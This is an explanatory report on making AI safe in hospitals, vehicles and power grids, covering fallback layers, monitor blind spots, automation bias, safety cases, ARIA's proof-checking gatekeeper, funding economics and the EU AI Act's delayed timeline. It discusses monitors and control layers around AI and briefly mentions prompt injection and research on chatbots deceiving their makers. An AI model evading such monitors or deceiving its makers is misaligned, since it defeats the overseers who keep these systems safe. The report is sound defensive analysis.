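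A driverless car could use the same arrangement. Its main AI might recognise a cardboard box ahead and plan to drive over it. A crude emergency system would detect only an obstacle and brake hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats every object as solid could change lanes several seconds earlier.

Diverse systems can fail together, as models from different suppliers do, so engineers can't simply multiply their failure rates to get the chance that all of them fail at once. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that no feasible test can establish that systems fail fully independently, and that some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

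### When stopping is dangerous

The last layer is a safe resting state, where a machine can stay until someone repairs it. For the cart, this means standing still with the brakes on. A train can also stop safely, as long as the signals hold back the trains behind it, but other services can't simply stop.

| Service | What happens if it stops | What has to take over | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alerts | Staff lose a warning | Nurses' ordinary checks | Within hours |
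| Car on a freeway | It blocks fast traffic | A controller that can reach the shoulder | Within seconds |
| Ventilator | The patient may stop breathing | A fixed breathing pattern, or a hand-pumped bag | Within a minute or two |
| Grid balancing | Supply and demand drift apart | Conventional automatic controls | Within seconds |

A ventilator or a power grid needs a backup that keeps the service going, perhaps less efficiently, rather than one that switches it off. Such a backup costs more because somebody has to maintain and test a second way of doing the whole job. It also limits how much older equipment an operator can safely retire once the AI works well.

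Even a machine that can stop may do so in the wrong way. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull out of traffic, which is normally safer. Bloomfield and Rushby note that it dragged her for several yards. Staying still would have been better, but the software had misjudged the collision.

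The state a system falls back to when it fails also has to stay safe. When an earthquake struck the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, its running reactors shut down automatically, as they should. But the fuel kept producing heat, and the tsunami that followed knocked out power to the cooling systems. Similarly, one stopped driverless taxi is a minor nuisance, but in 2025 hundreds waiting for the same remote staff blocked junctions across San Francisco.

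### What happens when the monitor has a blind spot

Suppose an AI makes 10 million decisions and gets 10,000 of them wrong, or one in 1,000. A monitor that catches 99% of the errors lets 100 through, or one in 100,000 decisions. But suppose the monitor can't detect a tenth of the errors, perhaps because it uses the same camera as the AI. All 1,000 of those errors get through, along with 1% of the other 9,000, for a total of 1,090. That is about one error in 9,000 decisions, roughly 11 times as many as in the first case.

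| Arrangement | Errors that get through | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Monitor with no blind spot, catches 99% | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Monitor blind to a tenth, catches 99% of the rest | 1,090 | 1 in 9,200 |
| Monitor blind to a tenth, catches 99.9% of the rest | 1,009 | 1 in 9,900 |
| Two 99% monitors with the same blind spot | 1,001 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two 99% monitors with unrelated blind spots | 119 | 1 in 84,000 |

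Adding a second monitor of a different kind helps a great deal, even if it is no more accurate than the first. Adding one with the same weakness, or making the first ten times better at catching the failures it can already detect, barely helps. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore look for the failures the monitor can't detect before trying to improve its average score.

False alarms matter as well. If the monitor with the blind spot also flags one in 1,000 correct decisions, it will make about 10,000 unnecessary interventions, compared with 8,910 useful ones. These would make some of the hospital cart's deliveries late, but for a car that brakes hard on a freeway, each false alarm could cause a crash.

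Blind spots are hardest to avoid in perception. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle across a road. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's summary of the investigation, the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its sensors classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and the software never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that checked the car's planned route against the same picture of the road would have made the same mistake. A separate emergency braking system with its own radar might not have, but such systems cover only some hazards. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and useless against sideways collisions at junctions.

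Medical monitors that compare batches of patients can catch gradual changes but not sudden ones. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors a hospital's AI for distribution shift by comparing new patients' measurements with those of earlier patients. In tests on sepsis data from two hospitals, with batches of at least 500 patients, it always detected when the patients came from the other hospital and raised no false alarms when they came from the original one. It was much less reliable with batches of 25. A ward that admits 20 patients a day would take 25 days to fill a batch of 500.

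The system, AEGIS, also checks only the inputs. If a new treatment meant that the same blood pressure signalled a lower risk, the patients' measurements could look normal while the model's predictions became wrong. Afdideh and colleagues leave this problem for future work. To detect it, a hospital has to compare predictions with what later happens to patients, which takes longer still. One useful feature of AEGIS is that it judges separately whether a retrained model is fit to replace the current one and whether the current one is still safe to use. In one test it approved the new model and raised an alarm about the old one at the same time.

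### How well people work as the fallback

When designers can't build an automatic backup, they often rely on a person. The Uber car had someone behind the wheel, and federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. Experiments on automation bias show that such inattention is not unusual.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. The gauges showed the event to both groups, but students with the aid often relied on it instead of checking the gauges.

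Training helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms after showing them a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. *Automation Bias* (2012), a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, found a smaller average effect. Across the studies it pooled, wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26% compared with no advice.

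These experiments have limits, since the students weren't pilots and missing a gauge endangered no one. The radiologists received wrong suggestions in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a good system would give them. But rarer errors could make people less watchful, because checking would seldom turn anything up. A designer who assumes that reviewers catch 99% of an AI's errors, when they actually catch 46%, will expect 1% to get through instead of 54%. The person is therefore a weak safeguard against the AI's own mistakes, although people may still do better with AI overall. The Swedish breast-screening trial found more cancers with AI than without it.

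A person can also lose the skill to work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied this in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

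| | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures without AI | 795 | 648 |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 226 | 145 |
| Detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |

The adenoma detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced. The link with AI remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for other differences (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). If the AI caused the whole drop, about 60 more people would leave with an undetected adenoma for every 1,000 examined without it.

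However, the study was observational, and neither patients nor doctors were assigned at random. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other possible explanations, including changes over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani, a researcher at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The study gives some support to this kind of objection, because doctors who used the AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate. If the AI helps at all, something else had probably made adenomas rarer or harder to find.

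The result is therefore an early warning of deskilling rather than proof. If AI did erode these doctors' skills, occasional practice without it may not be enough to prevent this, because they were still performing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI.

Even a skilled operator may have too little time to take over when an AI fails. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how grid operators calculate the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action takes to work. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect itself in 20 minutes and rerouting the power takes 12. The operator has eight minutes to choose. An operator who has been following events may need three minutes, but one who has left the work to an AI may need ten, which is too long, because they first have to understand the state of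 the grid. Designers can measure how long operators need by switching off the AI without warning during drills and timing the response.

### Safety cases and standards

With so many layers, someone has to show that together they make the system safe. Engineers do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts with a main claim, such as "the cart will not injure anyone on the path". Smaller claims support it, for example that the scanner detects every object above a certain size, that the monitor reacts within 0.2 seconds, and that the brakes work in the rain. Each smaller claim needs evidence from tests, calculations or experience, and the safety case must explain why together they establish the main one. Writing this down exposes gaps. In this example, no claim yet covers a child's hand that is too small for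 the scanner to detect.

A safety case can also let limited testing justify longer use. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failing is only about even. But if engineers have examined its design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same *n* hours make it likely to run for another 10*n*. Ten thousand hours of tests can then support 100,000 hours of use, enough to run 11 machines day and night for a year. That year's record can justify a larger fleet. The method works for a backup controller simple enough for engineers to examine, but not for a neural network that nobody understands well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults. The calculation also has to start again if an update changes the system.

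The weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the safety case's writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. A safety case therefore needs independent critics and checking against what happens in use.

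UL 4600, an American standard for driverless vehicles and similar products, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark for crashes. It also has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, which measure whether the smaller claims within the safety case still hold. If a case claims that a car keeps at least a metre away from pedestrians, the developer has to count how often it comes closer. If one car often comes too close, it may have a dirty sensor. If the whole fleet does, the safety case is wrong, and the developer can find this out before anyone is hurt.

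Other vehicle standards address specific sources of danger. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera misreading a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both to machine learning, including how developers choose training data and monitor a model after release.

Two broader documents apply beyond vehicles. Sharma and Pursiainen note that ISO/IEC TR 5469 considers placing conventional safety functions around equipment that an AI controls. ISO/IEC TS 8200 emphasises that operators should be able to observe an AI system and take control of it, and that developers should verify that the handover works. The EU's AI Act makes similar ideas legally binding for high-risk systems. It allows full automation but requires that people can oversee the system and, where relevant, that the system has built-in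 limits it can't override.

These documents mostly list what a developer has to demonstrate, without setting a required level of safety. This is reasonable because no single threshold would suit both a cart and a ventilator, but it leaves much to the assessor's judgement. Afdideh and colleagues found the same gap in medical rules. American guidance lets manufacturers agree in advance on how they may update a model, but neither American nor European rules specify how far a model's performance can fall before manufacturers have to withdraw it.

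### Guidance for industrial control systems

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies similar thinking to power stations, water works and factories. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and turbines. CISA, the American agency for infrastructure security, and ASD's ACSC, Australia's national cyber security centre, issued the guidance in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States and five more countries.

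The guidance has four principles. Operators should understand the risks of AI, consider whether the task needs it, set up rules and tests for it, and build in oversight and failsafes. The second principle is easy to overlook, but an established tool may do the job with less complexity, and every added connection gives an attacker another way in.

The agencies' firmest advice is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, partly because they can make up plausible but false information. The agencies are more open to AI that only advises. Their worked example is a fictional system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, where the main risk is replacing equipment too early.

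CISA and ASD's ACSC also recommend sending data out of the control network to the AI, instead of giving the AI a permanent connection into that network. An AI without that connection can give bad advice but can't open a valve. If an AI controls equipment directly, operators should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. They should also ask suppliers for a way to switch AI features off, and train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine. Thapa and colleagues similarly recommend limiting an AI's permissions, requiring human approval for some actions and keeping a way to undo what it has done.

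This is sound advice, and much of it needs no new research. But it is voluntary, and operators must choose the thresholds themselves. It also relies heavily on human oversight, although the agencies acknowledge that an AI in direct control can cause problems that escalate before operators notice. For those tasks, safety depends mainly on the automatic limits. The agencies also observe that existing international AI standards suit office computing better than industrial equipment, so a small water company has little detailed guidance.

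### Safeguarded AI and the limits of proof

The monitors described so far apply rules that engineers wrote for one machine. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build a general method. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, calls this method a "gatekeeper", a checker that lets an AI act only within agreed limits and based on a mathematical proof.

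The method starts with a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which AI systems help to draft and human experts audit. The experts also write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability that the AI's actions will injure someone. An AI then searches for a proof that a proposed controller or action meets the specification. Nobody has to trust this AI, because a small, separately verified program checks the proof. Checking a proof can be easy even when finding it is hard. Similarly, finding the two primes that multiply to make a 300-digit number may be beyond any computer, but checking the answer takes one multiplication. If the AI can't prove an action safe, a more cautious backup controller takes over.

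Suppose an AI helps run a grid that has 1.5 GW of reserve. In the world model, demand can rise by at most 1 GW before operators can start another power station. To save fuel, the AI proposes switching off a 0.4 GW station. The reserve would then have to cover the lost 0.4 GW plus up to 1 GW of extra demand. That is at most 1.4 GW, so the checker allows it. It would block a proposal to switch off a 0.6 GW station, because the reserve might then have to cover 1.6 GW.

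If several new data centres can start work at the same moment, demand can really rise by 1.3 GW, and the action that the checker allowed would leave the grid 0.2 GW short. This would happen because the world model is wrong, even though the proof contains no mistake. The main objection to the approach is this problem of validity, which the 2015 research agenda also identified. *Formal Verification is Overrated* attributes the difficulty to gaps between what a specification describes, what the software does and what happens in reality. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* is sceptical that proofs will soon provide strong guarantees about machines in the physical world. Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative.

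*Formal Verification is Overrated* also argues that even a small modern model, with a few billion numbers inside it, is far too large for existing tools to verify. Dalrymple's design partly avoids this problem because the checker can examine each action as it comes up instead of proving in advance that the whole network is safe. The stop-or-go monitor on the hospital's cart works the same way.

The design also has two safeguards against a wrong model. The model can contain ranges instead of single forecasts, and a runtime monitor can watch for signs that reality has left those ranges. Wider ranges make the proofs safer but the AI less useful. In the grid example, experts could raise the limit on extra demand to 1.3 GW, but the checker would then forbid switching off the 0.4 GW station even on days when doing so would be harmless. The monitor can only spot departures that show up in its data,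 and it must spot them early enough for the backup to act. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, which defends this family of methods, attributes some of the criticism to misunderstandings but accepts that part of it reflects real disagreement and uncertainty.

The objection matters more for some tasks than for others. Physicists can describe the flow of power through a grid quite precisely, but nobody can write equations that predict what a pedestrian will do next. Dalrymple recognised this and looked for early applications that scientists already understood and could predict in principle, such as grid balancing and supply chains. The method therefore seems more promising for managing a power grid than for driving on a busy street.

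In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed specialised AI for the gatekeeper, saying it now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, 2025). In the revised plan of May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann adds that international agreement on using gatekeepers in time had become less likely. The £59 million programme now concentrates on tools that help AI agents write and check proofs. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA is funding eight cybersecurity projects and has dropped a planned second round for physical systems, though the first-round projects will be completed. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

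Software is an easier place to start because a program is already a precise mathematical object, so a proof about it needs fewer assumptions about the outside world. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which formally verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter. Provably secure software would help hospitals and utilities whether or not they use AI. But building it would not show that a gatekeeper can safely run a grid. Under its new plan, ARIA would attempt that later, as the tools mature.

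## Who should pay for robustness research, and how much?

British taxpayers fund Safeguarded AI, but hospitals and software companies anywhere could use what it publishes. The fifth premise of the argument for robustness research is that those who deploy AI won't pay for enough of it without being prompted. Economists would expect this, because other people bear part of the harm when their AI fails, and rivals can use published research for free.

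### Why a company may spend too little

When a service fails, much of the harm can fall on people other than its provider, as happens in power cuts. When an American household loses power, its supplier loses about 15 cents for each kilowatt-hour it doesn't sell. A 2024 study by the consultancy Brattle for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, put the cost to customers at about $35 per kilowatt-hour, more than 200 times as much. A utility that considered only its lost sales would therefore spend far too little on preventing outages. Regulators and angry customers can push it to spend more, but only if they know what it has neglected.

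Contracts can also leave customers to bear the losses from a supplier's failure. Delta put its losses from the CrowdStrike crash at $500 million. CrowdStrike's lawyers replied that its contract capped its liability to Delta in the single-digit millions. Delta sued anyway. If such caps hold, a supplier has much less reason to prevent a failure than its customers would like.

Research can be worth funding even when no single beneficiary would pay for it. Suppose a method for detecting unfamiliar scans would cost $10 million to develop and save each of 20 hospital groups $2 million. Together they would gain $40 million, but no group would pay for the work alone, and each would rather wait for another to do it. A developer could keep the method secret and charge for it, but then outside researchers couldn't check it. American utilities got around this problem in the 1970s by setting up the Electric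 Power Research Institute (EPRI) to do research at their shared expense. Congress had been considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity, which gave the utilities a reason to agree to share the expense.

Some companies already have strong reasons to invest in robustness. In 2023 California suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of its taxis dragged a pedestrian. General Motors, which had put more than $10 billion into Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis the following year, though it also cited cost and competition. Waymo has a strong reason to avoid the same outcome. Markets work fairly well here because crashes are visible and easy to trace to a company, but they work badly when buyers can't tell a robust product from a fragile one, as with Epic's first sepsis model.

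### When one company's safety depends on another's

A company may also refuse to invest in its own protection because others haven't. The economists Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal described this in *Interdependent Security* (2003), with airline luggage as their main example. An airline can screen every bag it checks in and still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

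Suppose two companies exchange data, and a serious failure would cost either one 100. A company that doesn't invest in security has a 10% chance of causing its own failure and a 5% chance of passing one to the other company. Investing costs 9.7 and removes both risks, but it can't stop a failure that comes from the other company. Each company can lose the 100 only once.

| Expected cost to one company | The other invests | The other doesn't |
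|---|---|---|
| It invests | 9.7 | 14.7 |
| It doesn't invest | 10 | 14.5 |

If the other company invests, investing pays, because it costs 9.7 and prevents an expected loss of 10. If the other doesn't, investing prevents an expected loss of only 9.5, so it isn't worth 9.7. The benefit shrinks because there is a 5% chance that the other company's failure would have caused the loss anyway:

10% × (1 − 5%) × 100 = 9.5

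The outcome is therefore stable if both companies invest or if neither does, but each company's costs are 4.8 higher if neither does. If neither is investing, a subsidy of only 0.3 would persuade one company to invest whatever the other did, and the other would then invest without help. Their combined costs would fall from 29 to 19.4.

With two companies, the trap exists only if investing costs between 9.5 and 10. That range widens as more companies connect. If ten others each posed a separate 5% risk, investing would prevent an expected loss of only about 6, so any cost between 6 and 10 could leave everyone unprotected. The model fits hospitals that share a network or utilities on the same grid, but not a sepsis model whose errors stay in one hospital. In that case, the argument has to rest on the ordinary reasons for underinvestment.

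### What governments and companies spend

Nobody publishes a figure for spending on AI robustness in essential sectors alone. The available figures cover AI safety more broadly, and each counts something different. The main public programmes in Britain and North America announced these budgets between 2023 and 2025:

| Programme | Announced budget | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (first funding) | £100 million | Testing and studying advanced models |
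| UK Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Tools for writing and checking proofs |
| UK Alignment Project (at launch) | £15 million | Keeping advanced AI under control |
| UK systemic safety grants | £8.5 million | Risks to society, including infrastructure |
| US Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, partly from a charity | Safety guarantees for learned systems |
| US AI Safety Institute (2024) | $10 million | Testing methods and guidance |
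| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Safety research |

The American institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Together these budgets come to roughly $300 million over several years, though the list leaves out military research and most ordinary university grants. Stanford's *AI Index* put private investment in American AI companies at $109 billion in 2024, and Pendleton and colleagues now expect hundreds of billions of dollars of private investment. Even if the true public total were five times as large, it would be under 2% of the private investment in 2024.

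Private spending on safety is harder to measure because AI companies rarely separate it from their other research. The charity Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research in 2025, and leading AI companies started a shared fund of just over $10 million in 2023. The OpenAI Foundation announced by far the largest pledge, $25 billion, in 2025. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) says this money is for "societal resilience in the age of AI", but the foundation's announcement also included health research and didn't say how much each would get, so it would be wrong to count the whole sum as safety spending.

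The labels also obscure which research matters for hospitals and grids. The University of Michigan did robustness research when it tested Epic's sepsis model on its own patients, but a count of AI safety grants would leave that work out. The count would include a study of whether chatbots might deceive their makers, which would do little to make a ventilator more reliable.

Safety funding is better judged by what the next dollar would achieve than by how it compares with spending on development. The gap between the two doesn't prove that safety is underfunded, because much of the development money buys buildings, chips and electricity. Carmakers, similarly, don't need to spend as much on brake research as on building cars.

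### How much would be enough?

A rule from computer security gives a rough ceiling on spending. In 2002 the business scholars Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed that, under two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a security breach, a company should spend no more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it expects from one. Suppose AI failures cost a utility $1 million a year and its customers another $20 million. The utility's ceiling would be about $370,000 if it counted only its own losses, and about $7.7 million if it also had to count its customers' losses. The right amount could be far lower, particularly if research has little chance of success.

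Nobody knows how much AI failures cost essential services, partly because no one collects incident reports consistently across sectors. Without that figure, any precise target for robustness funding, such as a fixed share of AI spending, would be arbitrary.

Money for safety might also do more good outside robustness research. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, meaning measures that limit harm whatever form AI risks take. Paper records, spare generators and trained staff help whether the cause of a failure is AI, a flood or a faulty router. The Iberian blackout supports their view, since the remedies investigators recommended had nothing to do with AI.

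Whether robustness research saves more per dollar than a better fallback depends on how widely people can use the research. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million for each day without its computers, and each year ordinary faults cause four such days and AI failures cause one. A better fallback costs $500,000 a year and halves the loss on all five days, which saves $2.5 million, or $5 for each dollar spent. A research programme costs $20 million a year and, if it works, halves the loss from AI failures at 1,000 such hospitals, which saves $500 million, or $25 for each dollar spent.

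A fallback is clearly the better purchase for one hospital acting alone. Research is the better purchase for a government if it has more than a 20% chance of working. If every hospital already had the fallback, research would save only half as much, but it would still be worth its cost if its chance of success were above 8%. Hospitals also have good reason to buy their own fallbacks because they get most of the benefit, but none has a reason to pay for research that helps the other 999.

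Fallbacks also can't help when nobody notices the failure. If a model quietly missed one kind of patient, staff who could easily work from paper would have no reason to switch to it. Funding for general resilience should probably come first where fallbacks are poor, and AI-specific money should go towards finding shared weaknesses and errors that go unnoticed.

Thapa and colleagues take a similar view of what to fund. Their criteria for judging AI in infrastructure include resistance to attack, but also how quickly operators can contain a failure after detecting it, whether people can understand the AI's output, how secure its supply chain is, and how well the organisation responds to incidents. They argue that the best defences rarely change the model alone. Their framework comes from a review of published work, so it shows what researchers have neglected but doesn't prove which remedy works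 best.

Funders can also pay for progress that would have happened anyway. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined many models' scores on general tests into one measure of capability, then checked how closely scores on safety benchmarks tracked it. Many did so closely enough that a company could present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety. Scores on fixed sets of difficult examples tended to track capability, while resistance to attacks designed for a particular model mostly did not.

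This is a good reason to choose grants carefully, though it doesn't make the benchmarks worthless. If larger models make fewer mistakes on foggy images, drivers benefit whatever the cause. But public money adds little there, because companies already want more capable models. It adds more where greater capability doesn't make models safer, as with prompt injection. A funder can check this before paying by comparing a benchmark's scores across more and less capable models that nobody had trained to be safer.

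### The Carnegie agenda

Timing affects the cost too. On 3 December 2026, the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, published *Load-Bearing*, a resilience agenda for American infrastructure by Pendleton and colleagues. The agenda followed a year of research and applies lessons from earlier technologies to AI. It is addressed to every branch of the federal and state governments, to businesses and to non-governmental bodies.

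Its central claim is that safeguards must be built in now, while operators are still choosing their systems, because later changes could be too difficult or expensive. The precedent is the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet. They have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton and colleagues think the stakes are higher this time. A failed model at a bank might produce a needless fraud alert, but a failed control system at a water company could cut off the water supply.

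They give two further reasons for urgency. AI needs electricity, water and telecommunications to run, so if the grid relies on AI, each depends on the other. And as AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in or reverse course. They argue that the current investment boom is strong enough to cover the cost of resilience measures.

Paying for robustness early can plausibly save money when a safeguard is cheap to include at the design stage. Adding a manual control to a $100 million plant might cost $1 million during construction and several times that after the plant has opened. But paying early can also waste money on protection that soon fails, as many defences for AI models have. The safest early purchases therefore don't depend on predicting how AI will fail, such as a way to switch it off, records of which systems use it, and contracts that let a customer change supplier.

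Kolasky, who co-wrote the agenda, makes more specific proposals in a separate article, *From Code to Concrete*. He calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the infrastructure that AI runs on, so that one failed component doesn't bring down the rest. Kolasky works for Exiger, which sells risk-management software, so he may gain from such spending. The proposal is still sensible, because nobody can plan for a common-cause failure without knowing what different services share.

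Some American politicians fear that such measures would slow the country down in its competition with China. Jackson (2026) argues instead, in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive AI strategy. This argument is more convincing for infrastructure than for AI laboratories, because a country gains little from being first to automate its grid if it then has to switch the automation off.

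### Grants, liability, insurance and procurement

Research grants address the free-rider problem best, because they pay for knowledge that anyone can use. But academics may solve problems operators don't have, such as how to protect a model that can be inspected and taken offline. Grants would be more useful if they paid utilities and hospitals to take part in the research, for example by running a new model alongside the old one without acting on its output.

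Liability deals with harm to outsiders. In the game with two companies, investing saves a company 9.5 if the other doesn't invest, but it also saves the other company 4.5. If each had to pay for the failures it passed on, investing would save it 14, more than the 9.7 it costs, so neither would need a subsidy.

Courts can't deliver this result if nobody can prove what caused an injury. The patients suing over the TruDi navigation system, for example, have to show that the AI misled their surgeon. The EU's revised product liability law, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, should make some such cases easier. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect in some cases that are too technically complex for the victim to prove. But it covers only harm to individuals, so an airline couldn't use it to recover losses from a software supplier. A small developer may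 also go bankrupt long before paying for a large disaster.

Insurance spreads the cost of a rare disaster over yearly premiums, and insurers can charge less to customers who take precautions. Insurers sometimes fund research too, as American car insurers do through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests have pushed carmakers to improve their designs. But insurers need records of past losses to set prices, and they struggle to cover many losses that happen at once. In 2025 Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could cover a $400 million loss at one company, but not one AI mistake that caused thousands of losses at once. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from ordinary policies. After the CrowdStrike crash, Parametrix estimated that cyber insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of the losses at the largest American companies.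 Insurance is therefore least reliable for the common-cause failures that make shared AI dangerous.

Buyers can use procurement rules to demand safer products. In the 1960s the American government set safety requirements for the cars it bought, and carmakers soon fitted many of the same features to the cars they sold to everyone else. A large hospital group could similarly refuse to buy a model unless the supplier provided test results from the group's own patients, promised to report known faults, and included a way to switch the model off. The group could start doing this immediately, without a new law.

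A small water company has no such power. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a workshop report from a Georgetown University think tank, lists differences in resources as one of its main findings. Small operators could buy jointly, or copy contract terms that a government had written for them. Purchasing rules also don't cover AI that staff use without permission. Thapa and colleagues give the example of workers who use public chatbots to troubleshoot equipment or write code.

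Suppliers of security products also want public help. OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration, including stronger basic cybersecurity and wider use of AI to defend industrial equipment. The coalition's members would sell much of what these measures require, so the report is better evidence of what the industry wants than of what gives the best value. Basic security is still worth paying for, since attackers mostly exploit known flaws.

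### What the EU requires, and when

Regulation can bind companies that ignore all these incentives. The most detailed law is the EU's AI Act, which treats some uses of AI as high-risk. Developers of systems for these uses must manage risks, test their products, keep records and make human oversight possible. They must also make the systems suitably robust against errors, faults and attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. For safety components in critical infrastructure, developers can generally certify their own compliance.

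These duties haven't started yet. They were due to apply to critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026, but an amendment published in July postponed them by 16 months, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

| Date | What must comply |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | New safety components in critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in many regulated products, including medical devices |
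| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

A private utility that installs a system before December 2027 can keep using it without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly. This exemption spares companies from rebuilding equipment that works, but it also rewards them for buying before the deadline and putting off major improvements afterwards, which is the wrong incentive for a technology that needs frequent correction.

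The delay was partly a research problem. The law relies on technical standards to specify how developers can comply, and the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers keep updated, shows that the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026. Legislators can order companies to make AI robust, but they can't enforce the order well until someone works out how to measure robustness, so grants and regulation depend on each other.

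The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows what counts as a safety component. It excludes systems used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure "would endanger health and safety".

The category could be narrow under draft guidelines from the European Commission. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, another law firm's briefing, lists three conditions: the developer must intend the AI as a safety component, the AI must help run roads, digital infrastructure or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity, and the government must have designated the operator as a critical entity.

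| High-risk in the draft | Not high-risk in the draft |
|---|---|
| Spotting anomalies that threaten grid stability | Forecasting electricity demand, if other systems handle safety |
| Monitoring traffic and adjusting the lights | Analysing traffic without changing anything directly |
| Sensing pressure in water pipes | Predicting gas pipeline repairs, if separate safety systems remain |
| Controlling fire alarms in cloud data centres | Predicting load on a digital network |

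Leaving out demand forecasting is reasonable as long as a grid's reserve and automatic protection stay independent of the forecast. If operators cut their reserves because forecasts had improved, safety would depend far more on the same model, and it is unclear whether the exception for dangerous failures would cover it. The Commission consulted on the draft until 23 June, before legislators adopted the amendment, so the final version may differ.

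The third condition leaves another gap, because the same model can be high-risk at a large designated utility and exempt at a small one that isn't designated, even though small utilities have the least power to demand evidence from suppliers. McCann FitzGerald notes that designated operators can require compliance through their purchasing documents. Other operators can copy those terms.

The EU regulates AI in hospitals and vehicles differently. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives robot-assisted surgery as an example of a high-risk use, and the law separately covers AI that ranks emergency calls or patients by urgency. Cars fall mostly under existing vehicle rules, which the EU can update to include similar requirements. The amendment to the AI Act moves machinery to the same lighter arrangement and lets the Commission waive duties that duplicate those in another law.

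### Can existing regulators do the job?

These changes are partly a concession to the argument that sector regulators can handle AI themselves. Those regulators know their industries and already have the power to act. California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo from freeways without any general AI law, and the FDA can recall a faulty medical device whether or not it contains AI. A new AI regulator would have to learn what sector regulators already know, and overlapping rules could delay products that save lives, such as safer cars.

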